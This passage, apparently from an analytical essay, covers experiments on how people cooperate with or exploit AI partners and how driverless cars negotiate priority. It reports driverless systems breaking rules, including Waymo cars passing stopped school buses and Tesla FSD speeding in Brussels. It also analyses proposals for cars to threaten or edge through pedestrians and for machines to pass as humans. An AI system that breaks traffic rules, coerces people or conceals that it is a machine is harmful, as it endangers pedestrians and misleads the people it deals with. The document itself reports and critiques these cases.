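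Exploitation of this kind seems to be weaker in Japan, at least in the Trust game. The difference between the countries in the Prisoner's Dilemma pointed the same way but was not significant when Karpus and colleagues compared the two gaps directly. They describe such exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data don't establish that. By their own calculation, the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a gap as small as the one they observed there.

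The cause is also uncertain. Japanese participants may have been more inclined to think machines can feel, more worried about their reputation, or quicker to imagine a person who would benefit from the AI's earnings. Even so, the result is evidence that the American figures don't apply to people everywhere, and a machine tuned to how people behave in one country may misjudge them in another.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

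von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested whether people treat machines selfishly because nobody seems to lose. Their experiment had 1,198 participants, 899 of whom made decisions. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of them better for the decision-maker. In some games the partner was entirely passive, and in others it had first chosen to leave the decision to the participant. The researchers varied whether the partner was a person or a machine and, if it was a machine, what they said about its earnings.

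They also reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments on cooperation with machines, to see what those participants had learned about the money. The table combines the two sets of results:

| Who receives the partner's earnings | Earlier experiments | Share of generous choices in the new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A human partner | – | 29.9% |
| An uninvolved person behind the machine | 7 | 24.3% |
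| The machine's programmer | 2 | 23.5% |
| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% |
| Not stated | 132 | 14.5% |

People were much more generous to a machine if they knew that its earnings went to a person. Whether that person was the programmer or a stranger made no significant difference. But people were still somewhat less generous to the machine than to a human partner, even though a human received the money in both cases, so having a machine as the intermediary slightly reduced generosity.

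von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave to the other side's money. Leaving aside any response to earlier kindness or unkindness, their model gives a person who is ahead of the partner the utility

u = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff

A person with this utility will give up as much as β / (1 − β) pounds to raise the partner's payoff by one pound. With a human partner, β was 0.35, so a person would give up at most a little over 50 pence. With a machine partner that had a human beneficiary, the figure was about 31 pence. When the machine had no human beneficiary, or participants had no information about one, β was close to zero and the tendency to return kindness also disappeared.

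Telling participants nothing about the money had nearly the same effect as telling them that the machine kept it. Afterward, 42 percent of the participants who had been told nothing said they believed that nobody got the money. Among 150 other people who read the same instructions but did not play, only 18 percent believed this. The players had a reason to prefer that belief, because it made a selfish choice look harmless.

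In 151 of the 160 earlier experiments, participants either learned nothing about the machine's earnings or learned that no human would receive them. Where those experiments found less cooperation with machines, the cause may have been both a dislike of machines and a sensible indifference to money that nobody would spend. In the new experiment, naming a human beneficiary closed about three fifths of the gap in how people treated a human partner and a machine with unstated earnings. That fraction applies to dividing money and might be different in a repeated game where both sides take risks. The older results are still informative about machines that seem to act for nobody, but they probably exaggerate how badly people would treat a machine that visibly acts for someone.

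The participants in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had no information about the bot's earnings either. von Schenk and colleagues therefore suggest that an operator might ease the conflict between disclosure and cooperation by disclosing both that the partner is a machine and which person it earns money for. Their own experiment did not test this in repeated play. The earlier Trust game gives some reason for doubt, because people still exploited an AI that earned money for an institution. People may care less about an institution than about an individual because an institution is more remote.

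### What narrows the gap

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, looked for a way to increase cooperation with machines without disguising them as humans. Nearly 2,000 people played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, they decided how many tokens to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. All the players were human, but in some groups the researchers told each player that the other three were machines. Any gap in contributions between the two kinds of group, which researchers call the machine penalty, therefore had to come from attitudes toward machines.

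In the basic game, people contributed about three fewer tokens when they thought the others were machines. This gap remained when players could pay to reward each other, and also when they could pay to punish each other. When they could do both, the researchers found no credible evidence of a gap, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small one.

Players may have been testing how little they could get away with when they thought their partners were machines, an explanation that fits the findings on exploitation. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, while people who thought they were playing with humans did not. The possibility of punishment seemed to stop the testing, even though players rarely punished anyone. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data,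 so it needs a separate test.

Conversation may also work, since people who could chat cooperated with GPT-5.2 at least as much as with another person. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that when people could chat before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat (repeating the partner's last move) with a human and unconditional cooperation with the model. Because almost everyone cooperated, the data can't show how patient people would be if the model started to defect.

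Labels also seem to matter less when people can't tell who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), where players saw only anonymous group totals, the group's behavior predicted cooperation, but whether a partner was labeled human or AI did not. Under either label, only a minority of participants expected their partner to cooperate and then defected. A driver facing a single robotaxi is in a situation closer to the Trust game, because it is clear which vehicle gave way.

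### From a few cents to an injury

The stakes in these games were tiny. The American players in the Trust game could win at most $2, and taking the AI's share put them in no danger. On a road or in a hospital, the machine often acts for someone who could be hurt, such as a passenger or a patient. The results on earnings suggest that people will then show more restraint if they notice that person. But a driverless taxi may be empty, or may look empty from behind, and a driver in a hurry has a motive to assume that it is. The self-serving guesses about the machine's money suggest that people can easily make such assumptions, though a guess about money is weak evidence of what someone will do when a passenger might be injured.

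The games also represent some tasks better than others. Karpus and colleagues focus on machines that serve somebody else, such as a driverless car that a cyclist meets in traffic. A doctor who ignores a dosing program or a patient who overrides an insulin pump usually gains nothing at the machine's expense. These situations are closer to the Stag Hunt, in which people cooperated with the AI nearly as much as with a person. Doctors and patients who resist a machine are more likely to doubt its advice or disagree with its objective than to want to exploit it.

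Experiments with physical tasks could come closer to the conditions of safety-critical work. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate repeatedly. The researchers varied the automatic braking and steering and tracked how the drivers made concessions to each other, including after the assistance was switched off. They found effects on reciprocity that a measure of immediate performance would have missed. However, both partners were people assisted by machines.

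### Could hiding the machine be acceptable?

If a machine gets more cooperation when people take it for a human, an operator might argue for hiding what it is. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think the people who deal with the machine would have to make that choice. But asking them for permission during the interaction would reveal the machine, so they would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers compare hiding a machine's identity to auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen, but they note that the screen makes hiring fairer as well as more efficient, while disguising a machine may conflict with respect for the person it deceives.

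The case for disguising a machine as a human is weaker where someone could be hurt. Whether a partner is a human or a machine is safety information, because it helps people judge what the partner can perceive and how it is likely to react. A police officer who believes a human is driving may rely on a hand signal that the car cannot interpret. The people at risk may also include bystanders who never agreed to be deceived. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt favors a right to know that one is dealing with a machine in most situations, and at a minimum wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

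Karpus and colleagues point out that disguise could also lead people to exploit other humans more, because they would never be sure whether a partner is human. The benefit of disguise also depends on the machine playing well, as the fights in the disguised block game showed.

An operator has more honest options, such as explaining what the machine will do or showing whom it serves. For example, a driverless taxi could display a sign when it has a passenger. But other drivers would then know that a taxi without the sign was empty, and might feel freer to push in front of it.

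## Who gives way to a driverless car

When a person and a driverless car reach the same stretch of road at the same time, one has to let the other through. Each does better by going first, but a crash is far worse for both than a short wait. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, used the game of chicken to predict how driverless cars would change city streets. The full argument, published in a planning journal in 2018, starts with pedestrians, who usually yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have much more to lose and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. A driverless car removes that doubt because its makers program it to obey the law and avoid risk. A pedestrian who leaves it enough room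 to brake can therefore step out at any time, and cyclists and other cars can do the same. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

### What a small chance of refusal does

Suppose that giving way costs either side 2 seconds, and that each side would accept a delay of up to 100 seconds to avoid a crash. (This is far too low for a real crash, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The table shows the payoffs in seconds, with the car's first:

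| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | −2, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Car goes | 0, −2 | −100, −100 |

There are two Nash equilibria in which one side goes and the other waits, and each favors a different side.

The pedestrian's choice depends on how often the car does not yield. If this happens with probability q, the pedestrian loses 100q seconds on average by stepping out and always loses 2 seconds by waiting. The two losses are equal when q is 2 percent, so the pedestrian should wait if q is higher and go if it is lower. If the car always yields, the pedestrian can go every time without any loss.

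The break-even refusal rate is the loss from waiting divided by the harm from a crash, both measured in seconds. Someone who loses 2 seconds by waiting and considers a crash as bad as losing a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, will wait if the car refuses to yield more than once in 500,000 encounters. The rare drunk or inattentive driver is therefore enough to keep most people on the curb. But for someone in a great hurry, waiting may be as bad as losing 10 seconds. Their break-even rate is five times as high, so a refusal rate that deters most people may not deter them.

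The table also has a third equilibrium, in which each side refuses to give way 2 percent of the time. Both refuse in one encounter out of 2,500, and the car loses 2 seconds on average, the same as if it always yielded. It gains nothing from the threat of refusing because both sides wait in 96 percent of encounters. On a real street, two people who both hesitate will look at each other and one will move, so a single simultaneous choice is too crude a model.

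Millard-Ball's prediction also requires pedestrians to know which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that pedestrians who can't tell may keep waiting. But a 2018 consultation summary from the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales reports that trials had produced many examples of pedestrians stepping in front of automated vehicles. In the worst case, a machine yields to everyone and never gets anywhere, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

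### Sequential Chicken

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the single choice into a series of choices. In their model, Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. Each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They crash if both are on the crossing point or the square just before it at the same time.

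If the car is y squares away and the pedestrian x squares away, their choices lead to one of four new positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Here v is the pair of average payoffs the two can expect from a position if both play well from then on, minus the time they lose. The value v(y, x) is what they get at the Nash equilibrium of this table. Each value depends on values closer to the crossing, so a computer can solve the game by starting at the end and working backward.

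Suppose that both are three squares away, a turn lasts one second and a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds. They pass safely only if exactly one of them slows down. If both go fast, they crash immediately, and if both go slow, they end up two squares away, where a crash is unavoidable. Since they can't agree on who slows down, each does so about half the time. They therefore crash about half the time, which gives the position a value of about −50 seconds for each. At four squares, this is the value of both going slow, and solving that table gives about −34 seconds. Repeating the calculation for five squares gives about −21. The danger shrinks with distance because every extra turn gives one of them another chance to slow down.

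Both sides mostly keep going when they are far from the crossing, and they become more likely to slow down as they approach. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one passes first. But Fox and colleagues showed that if the two sides signal their intentions only through their positions, there is always some chance that neither slows in time.

The model leaves out steering, stopping completely, gestures and horns. In its basic form, it also assumes that a crash is equally bad for both sides. If a crash is worse for the pedestrian, the car goes first more often. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, note that by this logic it can be rational to buy a heavy vehicle so that others will yield to it, at least until everyone else buys one too. Traffic may work this way, but that isn't a good reason to design machines to do the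 same.

### Twenty-seven pedestrians and a very slow car

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model with a small research car that carries one passenger. Every half second, the car set its speed from the solution to Sequential Chicken, using a crash penalty of 100 seconds. For safety, the researchers capped its speed at 0.2 meters per second, about a seventh of normal walking pace. They also slowed the pedestrians by making them step on every floor tile. An experimenter rode in the car and could stop it at once by releasing a switch. If they did so because a participant was in danger, the researchers counted the crossing as failed and the participant as "dead".

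Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. The recordings contain 572 states in which the pedestrian and the car were on course to collide, and the pedestrian ended up going first in 57 percent of them. After each pedestrian win, the experimenter started the car closer to the crossing, and after each loss, farther away. This kept the contests close, so the 57 percent doesn't measure how often pedestrians would go first on a street.

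Pedestrians became more likely to slow down as they got nearer, much as the model predicts. However, the model fitted their behavior best when it treated a crash as no worse than a 3-second delay. If waiting takes 2 seconds, as in the earlier example, a person with that preference would step out even if the car failed to yield almost two times in three, a risk nobody takes in real traffic.

One explanation is that the participants felt safe. The car was too slow to do much damage, and they knew the experimenter could stop it. The experimenter made three emergency stops, and each time the participant admitted to testing the experimenter on purpose. All said they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

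Soni and Fox also suggest that the 3 seconds may measure the discomfort of having a car come very close, which is much less bad than being hit. The model applies the penalty whenever both sides are in the same small area, even if they don't touch. Apart from the three emergency stops, almost everyone who still faced a conflict on reaching the collision area yielded. The model makes no prediction for that point, because it treats the penalty as already applied. Soni and Fox think these people may have frozen in surprise at how close the car was.

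In earlier experiments reviewed by Camara and Fox, the best-fitting crash cost was also about 3 seconds when pairs of people walked toward each other in a laboratory, so the low figure doesn't seem to come from an attitude toward machines. The cost was close to infinite when people faced a simulated car in virtual reality. Nobody could get hurt there either, but the virtual car could run into them. People may therefore have been responding less to the danger of injury than to whether the car would keep going, which would fit Millard-Ball's argument. The experiments differed in many other ways, though, and none measured the effects of personal space and a possible collision separately.

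### Should a car ever threaten a pedestrian?

A car that sometimes refuses to yield will eventually hit someone. Camara and Fox themselves call it unethical to program a car to cause occasional crashes. They add that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated, because the programmers chose the risk in advance.

Camara and Fox propose replacing the rare crash with a milder penalty that occurs more often. To make a person wait, the penalty multiplied by its probability must at least equal the time lost by waiting. For a 2-second wait, a penalty equivalent to losing 100 seconds needs a probability of 2 percent, and one equivalent to losing 4 seconds needs 50 percent. They suggest using the discomfort that people feel when something enters their personal space, which extends to about 1.2 meters, and also mention horns and jets of water. If such a penalty is equivalent to only 4 seconds,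 however, the car would have to impose it on half of the people who step out in front of it.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should ever "edge through" pedestrians if someone who didn't move might be injured. According to their 2019 analysis, about 60 of the 125 respondents were strongly against it. About 30 argued in favor, most of them only under certain conditions. Charles Fox, a co-author of the Sequential Chicken papers, supported it most strongly, arguing that any vehicle needs a "credible threat" to make progress. The consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and allowing the car to touch them.

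This distinction removes most of the danger, but if the car always stops before touching anyone, people will learn that too. The threat will then work only on people who dislike having a car close to them, and they may not be the ones who take advantage of the car. Several respondents worried about pedestrians who are deaf, blind or in wheelchairs. Someone who can't see the car or move quickly would bear the discomfort, while a confident teenager might ignore it. The car may also misidentify the reason people are in its way. The consultation gives the example of a group standing around an injured person in the road, which a human driver would recognize immediately.

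Cities could also decide to give pedestrians priority. Millard-Ball describes how a city could either protect traffic speeds with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or do the opposite and give busy central streets to pedestrians, with drop-off points moved to the edge. A car that moves slowly through a crowd serves its passenger poorly, but the people in the crowd may be better off. The case for pedestrian priority is weaker if the car is also holding up an ambulance.

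### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Drivers can test a cautious car by cutting in front of it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this behavior in 25,906 short traffic recordings from the sensors of Waymo's cars. They compared human drivers who changed lanes in front of the Waymo car with those who cut in front of a human-driven car nearby. The gap is the distance between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the car behind it, measured as the car cutting in crosses into the lane.

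| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers cutting in typically left about 2 meters less in front of a Waymo car than in front of a human-driven car. Speed alone doesn't explain the difference, though many of these cut-ins happened on faster roads. When Alhuraish and colleagues looked only at cases where the car behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was 7.51 meters for Waymo cars and 9.25 meters for human-driven cars.

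They offer two explanations. Some drivers may exploit the car, knowing that it won't speed up to close the gap or show annoyance. Others may believe, correctly, that it will see them and brake smoothly. For them, 7.6 meters in front of a Waymo car could be as safe as 9.6 meters in front of a person who might be looking at a phone. The first explanation resembles the behavior in Karpus and colleagues' games, where participants trusted an AI as much as a person but repaid it less often. Under the second, drivers aren't disregarding the car or its passenger.

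The speed difference between the two vehicles was 80 percent larger when drivers cut in front of Waymo cars, but this is poor evidence of aggression. Alhuraish and colleagues take it as support for exploitation, arguing that drivers approach a Waymo car faster because they expect it to make room. However, a car that pulls in ahead at a higher speed is moving away from the one behind. By their own count, the gap was not closing in 91.4 percent of the cut-ins in front of Waymo cars.

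Gaps under 5 meters were less common in front of a Waymo car, which also counts against the idea that drivers are reckless around it because they expect it to yield. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's own braking may have prevented such gaps. The car also tends to follow at a greater distance than people do, which may create openings that a human driver wouldn't leave. The recordings don't show whether the drivers had noticed that the car was driverless.

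A comparison over time could help separate the explanations. If drivers cut in closely because the car gives way, they should leave more room once it becomes more assertive. If they cut in closely because it brakes reliably, greater assertiveness should matter little as long as its braking stays the same. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driverless cars keep at least 2 meters of extra distance, which would make each cut-in safer but also make cutting in easier.

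### Waymo's change of style

Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025. In Bindley (2025), *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He says this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco's busy traffic, where overly passive cars become disruptive. This concern is similar to the freezing robot problem, although nothing suggests that Waymo's cars play Sequential Chicken or threaten anyone with a collision.

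In one of Bindley's examples, a pedestrian said a driverless car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. In another, a car at a four-way stop went at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. Police in San Bruno saw a third make an illegal U-turn. One resident had heard from a friend that a car rolled through a stop sign, but Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

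Only some of these incidents look like attempts to gain priority. A car can make an illegal U-turn because it failed to detect the sign, and a second-hand story is weak evidence of a policy. Ludwick declined to discuss individual cases but said the cars are designed to respect traffic rules, which can conflict. A driver stuck behind a delivery truck, for example, can either block traffic or cross a double yellow line. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as most people would. This brings the car's objective closer to the preferences of the drivers behind it, but it also means the company decides which rules its cars may bend.

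It is still unclear whether the new style has made the cars less safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, per mile, the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The comparison included 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there.

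The researchers had to judge which incidents in the companies' reports a person would have reported, so the exact percentages depend partly on those judgments. Still, the difference is large enough to show that a cautious driverless car can have a very good crash record. But the data run from 2021 to 2024, before the driving style changed, so they can't show whether the assertive version is equally safe or worse. Crash rates also miss some of what matters when road users compete to go first, such as a pedestrian jumping back or a driver waiting behind a hesitant car.

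Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses illegally. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. By late November, Austin's school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including several after Waymo updated its software to address the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December, but the district reported further violations.

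These cases became public in the same months as the more assertive driving, but the timing doesn't show that one caused the other. Waymo said that in Atlanta the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign. If so, the car lacked information, and a more cautious car with the same view might have done the same. One blocked view can't explain the whole series in Austin, but a general failure to recognize the signals or apply the rule could. The situation also differs from Chicken because the law already determines who goes first. Whatever the cause, neither the car's makers nor the public want it to fail to stop for children.

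### Cars that plan around a driver's reaction

A car can also try to get other drivers to yield without making random threats. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published an early and influential planner that took into account how the car's own movements would change what a human driver did. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, describe the general method as one optimization inside another:

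a_R* = the robot's actions a_R that maximize R_R(a_R, g(a_R))

g(a_R) = the human's actions a_H that maximize R_H(a_R, a_H)

R_R and R_H are the total rewards of the robot and the human. The planner predicts the driver's best response, g, to each possible maneuver, then chooses the maneuver with the best result for the car. If it predicts that a driver will slow down to avoid a collision, it may nudge the car into that driver's lane to open a space. The planner needs a good estimate of what the driver cares about, and it assumes that the driver always reacts to the same maneuver in the same way.

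Sagheb and colleagues tested that assumption with 45 people online and 10 at a driving simulator. Each person met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At first, the car often got people to yield or slow down. By the last meetings, the people in the simulator made more progress along the road, and the online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start.

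The experiment opposed the interests of the car and the human more than ordinary driving does, except in avoiding crashes. The researchers rewarded the car for slowing the human down, while the human earned points for making progress. People might tolerate a car for longer if it were only merging. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about short tests, in which a planner can appear successful only because people haven't yet learned how to deal with it.

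Sagheb and colleagues then built a planner that also estimates how people's strategies change from one meeting to the next. In a study, 20 drivers met each version of the car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The new planner maintained its influence over drivers better than the older method and caused fewer collisions at the intersection. Adding random noise to the older planner did not work as well, so erratic driving alone did not explain the new planner's advantage.

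But the drivers also found the new planner harder to predict. In a related experiment, the researchers had made a drone switch between aggressive and cautious behavior so that people couldn't work out when it would yield. This unpredictability makes people more likely to give way, for the same reason that pedestrians stay on the curb if cars occasionally refuse to yield. On a public road, though, it would also affect nearby cyclists and drivers who aren't part of the interaction but need to know what the car will do next.

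## Who decides how fast the car goes

The previous section described conflicts between a driverless car and people outside it. A car that still has a driver can also conflict with that driver, and speed is an obvious source of disagreement. The driver may be late, or may want to stay under the limit to avoid a fine. The car's maker wants satisfied customers and may think a car should move with the traffic. Legislators set the limit partly for people outside the car.

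A 5-kilometer trip across town takes 10 minutes at a steady 30 km/h and just under 7 minutes at 44 km/h. The driver saves about 3 minutes by going faster, but pedestrians bear much of the extra risk. The faster car carries more than twice as much energy into a crash, because kinetic energy rises with the square of the speed.

### Intelligent speed assistance

European Union law leaves the choice of speed to the driver but requires new cars, vans, trucks and buses to have intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers when they exceed the local limit. This requirement, set out in Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, has applied to newly approved models since July 6, 2022, and to all newly registered vehicles since July 7, 2024.

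The system may take the limit from road signs, roadside signals, electronic maps or a combination of these. A supplementary regulation from 2021 lets carmakers choose among four kinds of feedback. The car can flash a warning and then add a sound if the driver doesn't slow down, flash a warning and then vibrate, push back through the accelerator pedal, or gently reduce its own speed.

None of these binds the driver, so the prompted speed is a default, not a safety limit. The regulation requires that drivers be able to exceed it, and if the pedal resists or the car slows itself, they can do so by pressing harder. They can also switch the system off, although it comes back on the next time they start the car.

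The classic evidence on overriding comes from a British trial led by the University of Leeds in the 2000s, before the duty existed. In the trial, 79 people drove cars that held them to the limit stored in a digital map unless they overrode the system. They sped less while it was active, but those who overrode it most tended to be the people with the most to gain from it, including young drivers, men and people who had intended to speed. The system intervened more firmly than a beep does, so the size of its effect may not carry over to today's cars. The pattern of overriding seems more likely to carry over, since a reminder that anyone can dismiss will mainly restrain people who speed by accident.

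Some overrides, however, correct the car's mistakes, as when a driver ignores a warning because the car has misread a road sign. A simple count of overrides doesn't separate these from cases where a driver ignores a correct warning and puts a preference ahead of the law.

### Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. In the United States, the driver picks one of five profiles, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, and the system sets the speed based on that choice. According to Just Auto, the profiles range from driving under the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively.

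Earlier versions also let drivers set a maximum speed, but press reports disagree about when Tesla removed this control. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal to July 2026. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, published on August 5, 2026, dates it to the release of FSD version 14 in 2025, and TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* also links it to version 14. The 2025 date is more convincing because the IT之家 report describes owners who had already seen the profiles change over several updates. SlashGear may have mistaken a new round of complaints in the summer of 2026 for the removal.

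Those complaints are partly about unpredictability. Some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit, and an update can change either profile considerably. A profile also controls how often the car overtakes and changes lanes, so somebody who wants brisk lane changes at a legal speed may find that none of the five fits. Many owners would rather set the speed themselves and have the profile determine only the driving style.

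Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, has called the maximum-speed setting an "anti pattern", an engineering term for a solution that looks helpful but tends to cause trouble. According to IT之家, the company would rather train the car to match its occupants' preferences. This could reduce how often drivers take over because the speed is wrong, which is already a common reason for takeovers. But a car that learns its driver's preferences perfectly will learn to speed if the driver likes speeding. This would solve the control problem between the car and its driver without resolving the conflict with everyone else on the road.

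### A speeding stop in Colorado

In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, released a video of officers stopping a Tesla that had been going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver said, "I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on." Autopilot is an older Tesla system, and press reports say he was using FSD. The police replied that drivers remain legally responsible whatever assistance they use, SlashGear reports.

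That is the usual legal position in the United States. FSD is a Level 2 system on SAE International's scale, so the driver is fully responsible for driving even while the software controls both speed and steering. The video shows how the police treat the excuse, but it doesn't establish which profile the driver had chosen or whether he had pressed the accelerator himself. The police would have given the same answer even if the excuse were true.

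This rule is reasonable because the driver can see the speedometer and use the brake. If blaming the software worked as a defense, every speeding driver with such a system would try it. A driver who picks Hurry should also expect the car to go faster.

The rule puts little pressure on the maker, though. Tesla decides how fast the car drives in Hurry on a given road and can change that speed overnight, but the driver pays the fine. The driver can no longer set a ceiling in advance and has to notice and correct each excess as it happens. A fine is supposed to influence whoever makes the decision, but this one affects Tesla only indirectly, if enough customers become annoyed.

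### The Brussels test

A driver can supervise a machine's speed only by knowing the limit, and in Brussels the machine often displayed the wrong one. The Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a new Model 3 for about 400 kilometers between July 20 and 22, 2026. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* gives a detailed account of the group's report:

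| Type of street | Places tested | Places where FSD exceeded the limit | Average top speed at those places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h |
| Residential zone, 20 km/h limit | 12 | 5 (42%) | about 26 km/h |

Johanna.be recorded the highest speed the car reached on each of 29 stretches in 30 km/h zones. The 44 km/h figure is the average of these peaks over the 16 stretches where the car sped. Several news reports present it as the car's average speed in those zones, but the average across all 29 stretches was presumably much lower. A peak of 44 km/h is still seriously over the limit for a street where children may be crossing.

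The car exceeded the speed limit even though the testers had chosen the Standard mode, set the permitted excess to zero and turned off the function that adapts the car's maximum speed to its surroundings. In many cases, the car recognized the 30 km/h sign and briefly showed it on the screen, but then displayed 50 km/h as the limit in force and drove accordingly. The displayed limit was wrong on about 90 percent of the 30 km/h stretches.

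This looks more like a factual error than a preference for speed. The software may treat the sign as applying only to a short stretch and then return to a default of 50 km/h. That default would suit many towns, but in Brussels 30 km/h is the general rule and 50 the exception, according to Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*. The signs were readable, since a Citroën C3 with an ordinary sign-reading system displayed the right limit every time on the same routes, as Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports.

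The Tesla also failed to display the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets in the test. Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists on these streets, but the car tried to several times, and the driver sometimes had to stop it. Otherwise, the testers found it cautious and courteous toward pedestrians and cyclists. It often gave way to them without being forced to, but a car that does this can still drive too fast for people it hasn't detected yet.

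The test covered one car over three days in dry weather and came from a group that campaigns on the issue, so its percentages are a poor estimate of how often FSD speeds across Europe. But FSD made the same mistake on nine out of ten stretches, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Flemish transport ministry had approved FSD in Belgium. A spokesperson for the ministry told Reuters that the system continually learns and that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). Johanna.be compared the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. The driver is still supposed to read the signs, but the display is the most convenient way to check what the machine is doing. Here the display and the car's speed had the same error,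 so a driver who compared them would have found nothing wrong.

### Keeping up with traffic

Tesla argues FSD should be compared with how people really drive. In figures published before a European committee meeting in October 2026, the company said the system travels at or below the speed of surrounding traffic 98 percent of the time. Based on 100 million kilometers on EU roads, it also said a crash is 4.1 times less likely with FSD than with manual driving, according to *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026).

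The crash figures deserve some weight, but Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's collection of evidence for European regulators, acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies separate types of road without controlling for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If people turn FSD on when driving is easy and take over when it gets difficult, the system will look safer than it is.

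The 98 percent figure measures whether the car matches traffic, not whether it obeys the speed limit, so a car doing 60 km/h in a 50 zone alongside everyone else counts as matching. Surrounding traffic also can't explain the results in Brussels, where the car exceeded the limit slightly more often when the road ahead was clear. On clearly marked 30 km/h stretches with free-flowing traffic, it sped at 59 percent of the places, with an average peak of nearly 46 km/h.

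There is still a reasonable argument for keeping pace with traffic. A car much slower than the rest invites tailgating and overtaking, and its driver may feel safer going 58 with everyone else than 50 alone. But this argument applies to whatever speed is common. Everyone might be safer if all the traffic slowed to 50, but no driver wants to be the first. This is a coordination problem with a better and a worse equilibrium, and a machine that matches the speed of the cars around it helps preserve whichever one already exists. On a single-lane road, though, a few cars that kept to the limit would slow everyone behind them.

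European Teslas have two functions instead of the American profiles. Speed Offset sets the car's maximum speed a fixed percentage above the limit it recognizes. The offset could originally be as high as 50 percent, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the maximum to the car's surroundings, which may include the speed of other vehicles.

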